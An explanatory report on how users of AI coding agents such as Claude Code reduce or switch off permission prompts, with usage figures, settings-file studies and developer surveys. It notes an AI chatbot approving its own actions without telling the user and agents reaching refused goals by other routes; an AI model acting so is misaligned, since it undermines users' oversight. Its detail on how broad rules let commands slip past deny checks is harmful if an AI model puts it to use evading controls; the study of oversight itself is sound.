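# Switching Off Permission Prompts: How Ordinary Users Remove Human Oversight of AI Agents

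## How permission prompts work and how people switch them off

A coding agent is an AI system that works on software by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Because such an agent has the same rights over the computer as the user, its makers built in permission prompts, which are questions the user must answer before the agent can take certain actions. Agents that handle email, calendars or web browsing often use permission prompts too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15 of them.

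Permission prompts are tedious, and most products that use them offer ways to see fewer. People who use these options usually want to get work done and don't want an uncontrolled agent. Others do want one, and run agents without human checks or with harmful goals to provoke, test something or prove a point. It is hard to say which group puts more uncontrolled agents into the world, partly because "uncontrolled" and "more" can each mean several things.

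### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing login test. The language model cannot read or change files itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a request to use a tool, such as to read a file or run a command. The program around the model, called the harness, receives the request and either carries it out or does not.

The first requests are usually to read files. In Manual mode, the Claude Code setting with the most prompts, the harness allows reads inside the project folder without asking, along with a fixed list of shell commands that only display information, such as `ls`, `cat` and `grep`. Then the model proposes an edit to the login code, and after that `npm test`, which runs the project's tests. Either could do damage, so the harness checks its rules. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules,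 then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule blocks the command and an allow rule runs it. If nothing matches, the harness displays the command and waits. The user can approve it once, approve it and save the answer, or refuse. According to Anthropic, the user can also attach a note to the model with the answer.

Whatever happens, the outcome goes back to the model as new text, the model proposes its next step, and the loop starts again. Wang and colleagues estimate that a request as ordinary as "refactor the authentication module" can trigger dozens of prompts.

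The harness, not the model, enforces the rules. An instruction such as "never push to the main branch" affects what the model tries to do, but a deny rule on the push command blocks the push whatever the model tries. Approving a command also allows everything that command goes on to do. Anthropic warns that in Manual mode an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can, unless it runs in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach.

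### The ways to see fewer prompts

People usually want fewer permission prompts because answering them takes time. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) concedes that under the default at the time, which asked for approval of every edit and command, users could not start a large task and walk away. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), also from Anthropic, adds that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

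Claude Code offers most of the possible remedies. The table is based on Anthropic's *permission modes*, with details from an earlier edition, *Choose a permission mode*.

| Way to reduce prompts | What runs without a question | What still stops an action |
|---|---|---|
| Approve once | Only the action on the screen | The user, at the next prompt |
| "Don't ask again" | That command, permanently, in that project folder; for file edits, until the session ends | Deny and ask rules; a prompt for any command that no rule covers |
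| Allow rule written by hand | Every command that fits the pattern | Deny and ask rules; a prompt for deleting critical folders such as the home directory |
| Automatic file edits | Edits and a few file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder | Prompts for most other shell commands, for paths outside the folder and for protected configuration files |
| Sandbox with automatic approval | Shell commands that run inside the enclosure | The operating system's limits on files and network; deny rules; ask rules that name a command |
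| Auto mode | Nearly everything, after a second model has checked it where a check applies | The second model's refusals; deny and ask rules; a return to prompts after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything, with no check | Deny and ask rules; a timed prompt for deleting critical folders; a few tools that require a human answer |

For shell commands, "Don't ask again" never expires, though it looks like one of the milder choices. Claude Code keeps the saved rule narrow. If the user gives that answer to `git status && npm test`, it saves a rule for `npm test` alone. Rules that users write by hand can be far wider than they look. An asterisk matches any text, so `Bash(git * main)` allows pushing code to the main branch as well as viewing its history. Another of Anthropic's examples, `Bash(devbox run *)`, also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the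 current folder, because `devbox run` executes whatever follows it. A rule that allows any Python command is close to permission for everything, since a Python script can do whatever the user can.

Saved permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues describe "always allow" clicks that only widen an agent's access, and they found just two products with a way to narrow it again. This criticism seems too harsh on Claude Code, where the `/permissions` command lists the saved rules and lets the user manage them, but it is fair for some other products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one of them, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, they found no way inside the app to revoke access to a folder once the user had granted it.

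In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, answers permission prompts in place of the user. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. When Claude Code sends it a request, it first strips out the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the classifier directly. Reads and ordinary edits in the project folder skip the check. By default the classifier refuses, among other things, to let the agent download and execute code, deploy to production, overwrite shared history with a forced push, or start another agent that has neither human approval nor a sandbox. Claude Code also suspends the broadest allow rules while the mode is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier. The classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a boundary, but it can miss the boundary in a long session, because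 it rereads the conversation each time to find it and the harness may have condensed the conversation and dropped the message.

Bypass mode, which users call "YOLO mode", drops the classifier as well. Users start it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated containers or virtual machines. Claude Code shows a warning the first time the mode is started interactively. Once the user accepts, the warning does not appear again unless somebody deletes the saved acceptance. The agent still asks before deleting a critical folder. In the terminal, if nobody answers within two minutes, the harness refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with something else. This check covers two deletion commands and can miss some forms of them. A recent version lets users turn off even this check through an environment variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`.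 Bypass mode does not check for commands that send private files to a stranger's server unless the user has written a rule against them.

### The change of default in 2026

Until August 2026, Claude Code showed permission prompts by default. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March and to all users on 10 July. New sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began starting in auto mode on 14 August, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan have also started in auto mode, except in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set another default keep it, though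 Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch.

So a new user of Claude Code now gets few prompts by default and has to act to get more. Someone in Manual mode can also leave it easily. The prompt for a shell command includes the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users see that option when they are most likely to be annoyed.

The two main reasons Anthropic gives for the change are that many users approve prompts by reflex and that agents can work for longer without them. The second reason is also commercial, because the company sells the agent's work. In the spring, Wang and colleagues found no product that automatically checked an agent's actions against the user's request, and took this as evidence that makers had settled on human checks. That is now partly out of date, because auto mode comes close to being such a product, although user-written rules and the fallback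 to prompts keep some human control.

Codex has its own version of auto mode, called auto-review, which was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested it. It also has a Full Access mode. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to turn that off. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which gives the model a remote browser, they found no permission settings or prompts, and the agent accessed Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved its own actions without telling the user, such as creating an email draft, even when the tool was set to "Needs approval", so some users have lost a prompt that they believe is still on.

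### What goes when the prompt goes

A permission prompt can show the user a command before it runs, let them refuse that particular action, and make the agent wait, which gives them a moment to stop the whole run or redirect it. All three benefits depend on the user reading the prompt, so someone who presses Enter every time has a veto in name only.

A developer who turns on bypass mode and stays at the screen can no longer reject a command before it runs. They can still see what the agent is doing, but less well, because commands scroll past as they run and some finish before anyone could read them. They can also interrupt the agent, but only after noticing a problem. That is enough to stop an agent that spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but it is almost no help when a single command empties a database.

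If the same developer starts the agent inside a sandbox and goes to lunch, nobody knows what it is doing or can veto an action or step in while it works. The developer can only read the transcript afterward. The protection comes from a limit chosen in advance, with the operating system blocking connections to other machines and writes outside certain folders. Fatigue doesn't weaken this limit, as it does a person's attention to prompts. But the limit applies regardless of an action's purpose, so an agent can still delete the project it was meant to repair. A sandbox that holds the owner's passwords and has an open internet connection protects very little. Some commands may also run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and by default the agent can retry a sandboxed command outside it. That retry needs approval, but an allow rule or bypass mode can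 grant it without a prompt. A strict setting turns the retry off.

Suppose the developer leaves the agent running overnight in bypass mode on an ordinary laptop that is logged in to email, cloud servers and the company's code. Nobody knows what it is doing, nobody can refuse an action or stop the run, and no sandbox limits the damage. Only this case is a fully uncontrolled deployment, meaning that an agent acts on real files, accounts or networks with no person watching and no sandbox or independent check to stop it. The few safeguards left in bypass mode make little difference because they mostly concern deleting whole folders.

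An unattended agent in auto mode comes close to this. No person can block its actions, but the classifier can, so how controlled the agent is depends on how many bad actions the classifier lets through. The fallback is also weaker than at a terminal, where the harness goes back to asking the user after repeated refusals. In a scripted run there is no one to ask, so the harness blocks the refused action and the agent keeps working, possibly towards the same goal by another route.

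An agent running without oversight may still be possible to stop. A developer who leaves one running overnight can end the process in the morning. Most casual cases probably end this way after some hours, though always-on personal agents, which run continuously with standing access to their owners' accounts, may not. Someone who releases an agent on purpose may not want to stop it, and may have set it up so that others cannot.

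### What "larger" could mean

Is casual removal of human checks a larger source of uncontrolled agents than deliberate release? "Larger" has at least three meanings here, and the answer may differ for each.

The easiest way to compare casual removal of oversight with the deliberate release of rogue agents is to count the agents. Casual removal has an obvious advantage on this measure, because coding agents have a great many users and few people set out to release a rogue one. But the size of the gap depends on the unit. In an invented example, 100,000 casual runs last one hour each, and ten deliberately released agents run without a break for thirty days. Casual runs outnumber deliberate ones by 10,000 to one, but by hours of uncontrolled running the ratio is 100,000 to 7,200, or about 14 to one.

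Total harm is the number of hours agents run uncontrolled, times the rate of harmful actions per hour, times the average severity of each action. A casually unsupervised agent is usually trying to do something its owner wants, so most of its hours should be harmless and its accidents should mainly affect the owner. An agent with a harmful goal could have a much higher rate of harmful actions and direct them at strangers. Casually unsupervised agents could still cause more total harm because they run for more hours, but we can't establish that from a count of users who turned off their prompts without some estimate of the rate and severity of harmful actions.

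Or it can mean a greater chance of a catastrophe, harm on a scale that a society could not easily repair. Averages are of little use here, because one agent could be enough. The most obvious case is a capable agent whose operator wants destruction and keeps it running. Casual removal of oversight could also contribute to a catastrophe, because great numbers of agents run the same few models with the same settings. A single flaw, or a single piece of hostile text that many of them read, could make many of them harmful at once. The number of unsupervised agents would then directly affect the size of the disaster, so an increase in risk in the first sense would add to risk in the third.

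## What usage records and published settings files show

Anthropic can see when a Claude Code user approves an action, refuses one, interrupts the agent or turns off permission prompts, and it published some of these records in 2026. UpGuard, a security company without access to such records, read settings files that developers had left in public code repositories. Anthropic sells the agent, and by August it was also arguing that its classifier should replace permission prompts, so a high approval rate helped its case. UpGuard benefits commercially from finding alarming settings. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but they probably influenced which ones the companies published and how they described them.

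### Approval and interruption as users gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some in Claude Code and some through the company's public API, which other firms use to build their own agents. For Claude Code, the company measured use of "full auto-approve", which it describes as letting the agent run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached about 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. The figures cover only interactive sessions, where a person types to the agent, and only accounts opened after 19 September 2025.

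Anthropic thinks the gradual rise reflects growing trust, along with people adjusting a product that asked about everything by default. But the two ends of the curve may also represent different people. The study came out five months after the earliest of these accounts opened, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have disliked the prompts from the first week. Following the same accounts from their first session would separate the two explanations, which pooling everyone by session count does not.

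Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets both increases as a change in the style of oversight. In its view, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company also argues that laws requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would benefit commercially if no such law passed.

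The evidence that users actively monitor the agent is weaker than that argument needs. Even at the higher rate, the agent ran uninterrupted in 91% of turns, and the records don't show whether the user was watching during those turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of interruption, roughly seven in ten such sessions would have none. Each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

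Users also seem to interrupt agents more to steer them than to check their safety. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The published list isn't exhaustive, but it has no category for stopping a dangerous command. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

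Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and in 11% of the pauses that Anthropic sampled, it was asking for approval or confirmation. Anthropic counts these pauses as a kind of oversight. Auto mode, which came later, weakens this oversight because, according to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them.

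Most auto-approved work probably happens in short bursts, with the user back at the keyboard between them. The median turn in the February study lasted about 45 seconds, so the 40% figure for experienced users does not mean that 40% of their sessions ran overnight. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

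### The figures from August

Anthropic published more figures in August, in its announcement making auto mode the default. The table shows them alongside the February figures and an approval rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March.

| Figure for Claude Code | Share of what | Date and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| About 20%, rising to over 40%, ran on full auto-approval | Interactive sessions, by how many the user had run before | February 2026; accounts opened after 19 September 2025 |
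| About 5%, rising to 9%, ended in an interruption | Turns, by the user's experience | February 2026; same accounts |
| Users approved 93%, later 97% | Permission prompts | March and August 2026 |
| Users rejected 39% | Plans that Claude presented for approval | August 2026 |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | August 2026 |
| 62% had used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | August 2026 |
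| 49.5% had manually created an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users | June 2026 |

The drop from "over 40%" in February to "25%" in August does not show that fewer people were skipping prompts, because the two figures measure different things. February's figure covers sessions without any manual approval, which seems to include sessions where saved rules covered every command as well as those in bypass mode. August's figure covers only the mode in which a session began. It also combines new and experienced users, and February's average across both groups would probably have been between 20% and 40% too. The share of people skipping prompts could have risen or fallen. Auto mode also arrived between the two dates and presumably attracted some people who would otherwise have chosen bypass mode.

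The August figure also misses people who switch to bypass mode partway through a session. According to Anthropic, the flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` exists for this purpose. It adds bypass mode to the modes a user can cycle through with a keyboard shortcut, without starting the session in it.

A 25% share of sessions can come from a different share of users. Suppose ten users run 30 sessions each, all in bypass mode, and ninety users run ten sessions each in Manual mode. A quarter of the 1,200 sessions start in bypass mode, but only a tenth of the users have used it. The February finding that heavy users auto-approve more often suggests that the real pattern leans this way. If so, fewer people would work without prompts than the session share implies, and each of them would account for more running time.

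The approval rate is the most readily quoted figure, but it is hard to interpret. Refusals fell from 7% of prompts in March to 3% in August, which could mean that users had stopped reading the prompts or that a better model was proposing fewer bad commands. The rate also depends on which prompts users still see. Someone who saves a rule for running tests no longer approves each test, which removes easy approvals from the count, and someone who switches to bypass mode contributes no prompts.

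Even a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of prompts if three commands in a hundred deserved a refusal. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands but still thinks such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. It may well be right, but its own experiment with 1,053 paid testers and surveys such as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) are better evidence. In that survey, 61% of developers who reviewed code carefully often approved some type of action without close review.

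Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the 39% of plans that users reject. A plan is a written proposal that Claude makes before it changes anything. The comparison does suggest that people push back when a question interests them, but many rejections are likely to be ordinary requests for a revision, because the rejection option is currently "No, keep planning" and the user can then tell Claude what to change. Refusing a shell command is a different act, and there is no obvious reason why the two rates should match.

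The 62% figure is the least precise of the set. It combines people who turned off nearly all prompts with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command. The second group may still answer dozens of prompts a day. The figure is useful for estimating how many users have removed some prompts, but not how many run agents without oversight.

The 49.5% figure may be worse than it looks. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. It calls the interpreter rules essentially equivalent in practice to allowing everything. If both percentages are shares of all active command-line users, which is the natural reading, then nearly everyone with a shell rule has one that effectively permits anything. If they are shares of the people with rules, then about 24% of active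 users have such a rule. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

### How one "yes" becomes permission to run anything

Suppose a user in Manual mode asks Claude Code to count the rows in a spreadsheet. The agent writes a script and asks to run `python count_rows.py`. The user, who has already answered a dozen prompts that morning, picks "don't ask again".

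What happens next depends on how broad a rule the harness saves. For a test command, the dialog in Anthropic's documentation includes an option to stop asking about `npm test *`. A similar rule for this script would allow only `count_rows.py`. The agent could still change what the script does by editing it, and with automatic file edits turned on, it could do so without asking.

The saved rule can also cover all of Python. UpGuard (2026) describes Claude Code offering, after a user repeatedly approves similar commands, to save permission to run any Python script. *Claude Code (Part 4)*, a developer's blog post with a screenshot from January 2026, describes a case with PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. When the developer answered "don't ask again" to one `pwsh` command, Claude Code saved `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which allows any PowerShell command. Different versions of Claude Code may save different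 rules, so the rest of this example assumes that the user's click saves the broad rule, `Bash(python:*)`.

Claude Code saves the rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` at the root of the repository, the folder that holds the project and its history. According to Anthropic, the rule then applies to every later session in that repository, including its subfolders and any extra working copies, even after the user has finished the row count and forgotten the rule.

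Three weeks later the same user asks the agent to tidy the project. The agent decides that a folder of old data is in the way and proposes `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('data')"`, a one-line program that deletes the folder. No deny or ask rule matches, and the command starts with `python`, so the harness runs it. The user might have refused `rm -rf data`, the usual command for the same deletion, but no prompt appears.

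Other rules in the file may not help much. A user may have blocked the agent from reading `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords. Anthropic warns that such a rule applies to Claude's own file tools and to recognised commands such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Similarly, a rule against `curl`, a common download tool, doesn't stop Python from contacting the same server. The harness splits up combined commands, so `python count_rows.py && curl example.com` would still trigger a prompt for `curl`. But if the script itself launches `curl`, the harness detects only a Python command. A sandbox or a deny rule on Python itself would limit the damage in all these cases.

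Auto mode suspends a rule this broad but leaves it in the settings file, and Anthropic says such rules apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode. In the terminal, pressing the mode shortcut once from auto mode switches to Manual mode. A user who does this to watch the agent more closely therefore also restores the old Python rule.

The permission prompt lets users save a permanent allow rule with one keystroke, but its "No" applies only once. To refuse an action permanently, users have to open the permissions menu or edit a file. So even a user who approves and refuses requests with equal care will end up with a long list of permissions and few prohibitions.

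People also write broad rules on purpose. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes trying to approve commands by category, with a list that covered everything beginning with `git`, `gcloud`, `python`, `node` and `curl`, among others. The developer thought the list looked clean and intentional, but it allowed the agent to run any program and contact any server. The post recommends putting commands that a developer uses everywhere into a personal settings file, which applies to every project on the machine. Teams can also share rules through a project file stored with the code, so one person's rule can apply to colleagues who never saw the original prompt.

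### What UpGuard found in 18,470 settings files

Researchers can study these rules without a vendor's help when developers publish them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a guide to studying agents through the traces they leave in repositories, suggests using settings files to compare projects that give agents wide freedom with projects that supervise them closely. For a January 2026 analysis, UpGuard counted the permissions in 18,470 different copies of `settings.local.json` that it had collected from public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

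| Rule in the file | Share of files | What the rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Any `rm` command | 22.2% | Deleting files and folders |
| Any `curl` command | 21.3% | Downloading from, or sending data to, any address |
| Any `git push` command | 19.7% | Publishing changes to a shared copy of the code |
| Any Python command | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| Any Node command | 14.4% | Running any JavaScript program |
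| Any `bash` command | 2.6% | Running any shell command |
| At least one deny rule | 1.1% | Nothing; it blocks an action |

UpGuard's figures count files, though it sometimes describes them as users. The "4,101 users" it says allowed any deletion are 4,101 files, and a developer with ten public projects could have supplied ten of them. This matters for any comparison with Anthropic's data, because someone who allows all Python commands in one project out of ten counts fully in a share of users but supplies only one permissive file in ten. Per-user figures should therefore be higher than per-file figures, so UpGuard's 14.5% for Python doesn't contradict Anthropic's 43% for interpreters. The two figures also come from different populations, and Anthropic's is five months later.

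The sample is unusual because, as *Claude Code (Part 4)* explains, Claude Code automatically keeps this settings file out of the shared repository, so most developers never publish theirs. UpGuard presumes that the developers in its sample didn't bother to leave the file out because it held no credentials. They may be less careful than average, in which case the sample exaggerates how permissive people are. They may also be working on hobby projects, where a loose rule does little harm, while professional developers keep their files private. It is hard to say whether the sample overstates or understates permissiveness overall.

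The sample probably includes few people who always work in bypass mode. Allow rules have no effect in that mode, and its users see almost no prompts that would let them save one. In current versions, a project's settings file can't turn the mode on either. The users with the least oversight could therefore easily have the fewest entries in their settings files.

Some of UpGuard's warnings overstate the risk. UpGuard lists `find`, a file-search tool, as the second most common permission, in 29.0% of files, and calls it dangerous because one of its options can run other commands. But according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, a general rule allowing `find` doesn't cover that option or the one that deletes files. Ordinary searches with `find` run without a prompt anyway. Anthropic may have added this protection after UpGuard gathered its data, but allowing `find` adds almost no risk in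 versions that have it. Permission for `rm`, which deletes files, appears in 22.2% of files and is more serious, though Claude Code still asks before deleting a critical folder such as the user's home directory.

UpGuard's most alarming scenario is a self-spreading program. In 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected developers' computers and used them to insert malicious code into open-source projects they worked on. UpGuard argues that an agent with permission to download files, run code and push changes could spread something similar. It acknowledges that the attacker would first need a successful prompt injection. It reports the share of settings files that grant each permission, but not the share that grant all three.

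An attacker wouldn't need the full set, because one interpreter rule covers downloading, running code and pushing. The Python, Node and `bash` shares add up to 31.5%, but some files must contain more than one of these rules, so between 14.5% and 31.5% of the files had at least one rule that amounted to permission for everything. That range summarizes UpGuard's data better than the figure for deletions, which the company emphasized more.

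The 1.1% with a deny rule comes to about 200 files. The other developers may still care about security, since the prompt is lopsided and many people write their prohibitions in plain language, often in an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` that tells the agent how to behave. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites an earlier study of 2,303 such files, 14.8% of which had security-related content. The harness doesn't enforce these instructions, so a developer who writes "never delete the database" there and also saves `Bash(python:*)` is relying on the model to follow the instruction.

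### Figures for other makers' agents

Everything so far concerns Claude Code, but other coding agents have similar switches. *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, on codenote.pages.dev, lists several. OpenAI's Codex has `--full-auto`, which lets the agent act freely within the project folder, and `--yolo`, which removes the approvals and the sandbox. Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a "yolo" approval mode that users can combine with a sandbox.

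These differences would complicate a comparison even if all the companies published their records. A Gemini session in yolo mode might run in a sandbox, while starting Codex with `--yolo` turns its sandbox off. Counting both as "sessions without prompts" would group a fairly contained agent with one that has free access to the user's laptop. Anthropic's 25% can't be applied to the other companies either, because their defaults differ and people who dislike prompts may choose a product that shows fewer of them.

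One count from public repositories includes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and GitHub's Copilot. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%. Two of the 443 Cursor files and one of the 261 Copilot files had them. In the same collection, a third of the files that control GitHub's automated build jobs declared their permissions. The paper presents the agent figures as only indicative.

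Those numbers are very weak evidence of how much Cursor and Copilot users approve. The files are Cursor rules and Copilot instructions, which mostly contain written guidance on things like coding style, so a researcher wouldn't expect to find approval settings in them. Three files are also too few to support a percentage. The low share fits the view that developers rarely put formal limits on agents where colleagues can see and check them, but the paper can't show what those developers have set on their own machines.

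### What the records leave out

A session that starts in bypass mode counts toward the 25% whether it runs in an isolated container or on a laptop logged in to a company's live servers. The settings files don't show where the agent runs either, and a rule that allows any deletion poses little risk in a folder that the user can rebuild in a minute.

It is even harder to establish whether anyone was watching. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch tried to measure this with Claude Code activity data from customers of Jellyfish, which sells software analytics. It counted a turn as having low supervision if the human was actively involved for 30% of the time or less. By that measure, 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of the shortest 90%.

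Much of the contrast comes from the method. Jellyfish defines a turn as the stretch between one human input and the next, so the human almost by definition does little during a long turn. This measure doesn't distinguish a developer who watches the screen for an hour without typing from one who has gone home. The agent isn't always busy during a long turn, either. One agent in the sample ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another only checked something every ten minutes. Jellyfish also says that its data can't distinguish a user who interrupts the agent from one who adds information.

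Anthropic's February study estimates how often humans are involved with agents that other companies build on its API. Claude classified nearly a million randomly sampled tool calls, which are single requests by an agent to do something, and found signs of a person in the loop for 73% of them. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none but was nearly always right when it reported none. The true share is therefore probably lower, and at least a quarter of the calls seem to have had nobody in the loop.

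That is the closest figure in these records to a count of agents acting alone, but many of these agents are commercial products that may never have had a permission prompt to switch off. A company may also check the results later, where Anthropic can't see it, and some of the calls came from tests rather than real work. Long coding runs carry more weight because the sample counts calls instead of agents. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 of the 998,481 sampled calls.

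The Claude Code figures have the opposite problem, since they leave out the runs most likely to be unattended. The 25% and February's figures cover only interactive sessions. Developers can also start Claude Code from a script, for example to run every night, and Anthropic says such non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. According to Anthropic, current versions start these runs in Manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval, unless the developer has arranged for something to grant it. So a script that does real work usually depends on permission that somebody gave in advance, through an allow rule, auto mode or bypass mode. Leaving scripts out probably understates the share of work done without prompts.

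Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described as the first of its kind, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received only categories and percentages, not the conversations, and none of the three studies was about approvals. The August figures rest on Anthropic's own account, and the company gave no sample size or period for most of them.

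Anthropic could narrow several of these gaps with records it seems to hold already. It has published turn lengths and the share of sessions that start in bypass mode, but as separate figures. Breaking down the longest turns by permission mode, including scripted runs, would show how many hours agents spend working without prompts. It wouldn't show whether anyone was at the screen or, unless Claude Code records it, whether the agents were in a sandbox.

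## What developers say about approving and not approving

Anthropic's records show that people approve nearly every prompt they see, but not whether they read the prompts first. In the summer of 2026, two university teams asked developers about this. Neither team sells agents or security software, so their work is a useful check on the companies' figures, though both relied on volunteers describing their own habits.

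### Careful with code, less careful with commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Yinan Wu and four colleagues surveyed users of coding agents over five weeks in August and September. They first recruited participants through referrals and social media posts, mainly on LinkedIn. That reached mostly North Americans, so they recruited people elsewhere through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. A valid response could earn six dollars.

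Small payments for surveys attract bots and people who will answer anything. Of 583 submissions, the team dropped 122 for faults such as duplicate answers and failed attention checks, including five from respondents who identified themselves as bots or language models. It dropped another 251 because they took under 13 minutes on a survey designed for 20 to 30, and seven more after reading them, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". That left 203 submissions. The screening probably improved the data, but it may also have removed real developers who were in a hurry, and who may rush through permission prompts too.

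Of the 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The gap is small enough to be chance, so developers who read code carefully aren't noticeably more likely to read prompts carefully.

The 61% figure may make the habit sound worse than it is, because it counts anyone who often approved at least one type of action without close review. It would include someone who approves web searches this way but checks every deletion carefully. The team asked about seven types of action, and the share who often approved a given type without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Still, 21% is a high share for files that sensitive.

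Wu and colleagues suggest that answering a permission prompt is harder than reviewing code, because a code reviewer has a finished list of changes to check, while answering a prompt means predicting the effect of something that hasn't happened yet. Still, developers who inspected such lists were less likely to approve four of the seven action types, including destructive commands, without close review.

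Among respondents aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The difference remained after the team controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. But heavy users probably hear more stories and also face more prompts, and those two measures of use are too rough to fully separate the effects, so the result doesn't show that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Even so, warnings alone seem unlikely to fix the problem. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also approved without close review more often than others for six of the seven action types.

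The team also asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 people gave usable answers in their own words. Two-thirds wanted agents to be more reliable, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things: agents that show what they are doing (35%), agents that work within limits (34%), and agents whose mistakes people can undo (19%). One developer wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". The answers about limits include requests for permissions and approval checkpoints, so some of these developers want better prompts rather than fewer.

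### Why people stop reading

For *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, then based a survey on the interviews. The survey reached 115 people through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media. Its questions on permissions went only to the 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

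| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check more closely when an action writes, deletes or raises privileges | 76.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want to answer each time | 22.4% |

Respondents seem to use a few shortcuts to judge requests. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These rules are sensible, but they work only when the prompt shows what the action will do, and often it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. One of Salerno's interviewees approved an action,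 then saw the agent do something they hadn't expected. In the survey, 73% of the 115 respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behavior, yet 63% also doubted whether agents did what they claimed.

The interviewees gave several reasons for approving requests without reading them. One said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third, with three hours left to deliver, didn't intend to read anything and would test the result afterwards. A fourth worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again. According to Anthropic, its customer Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

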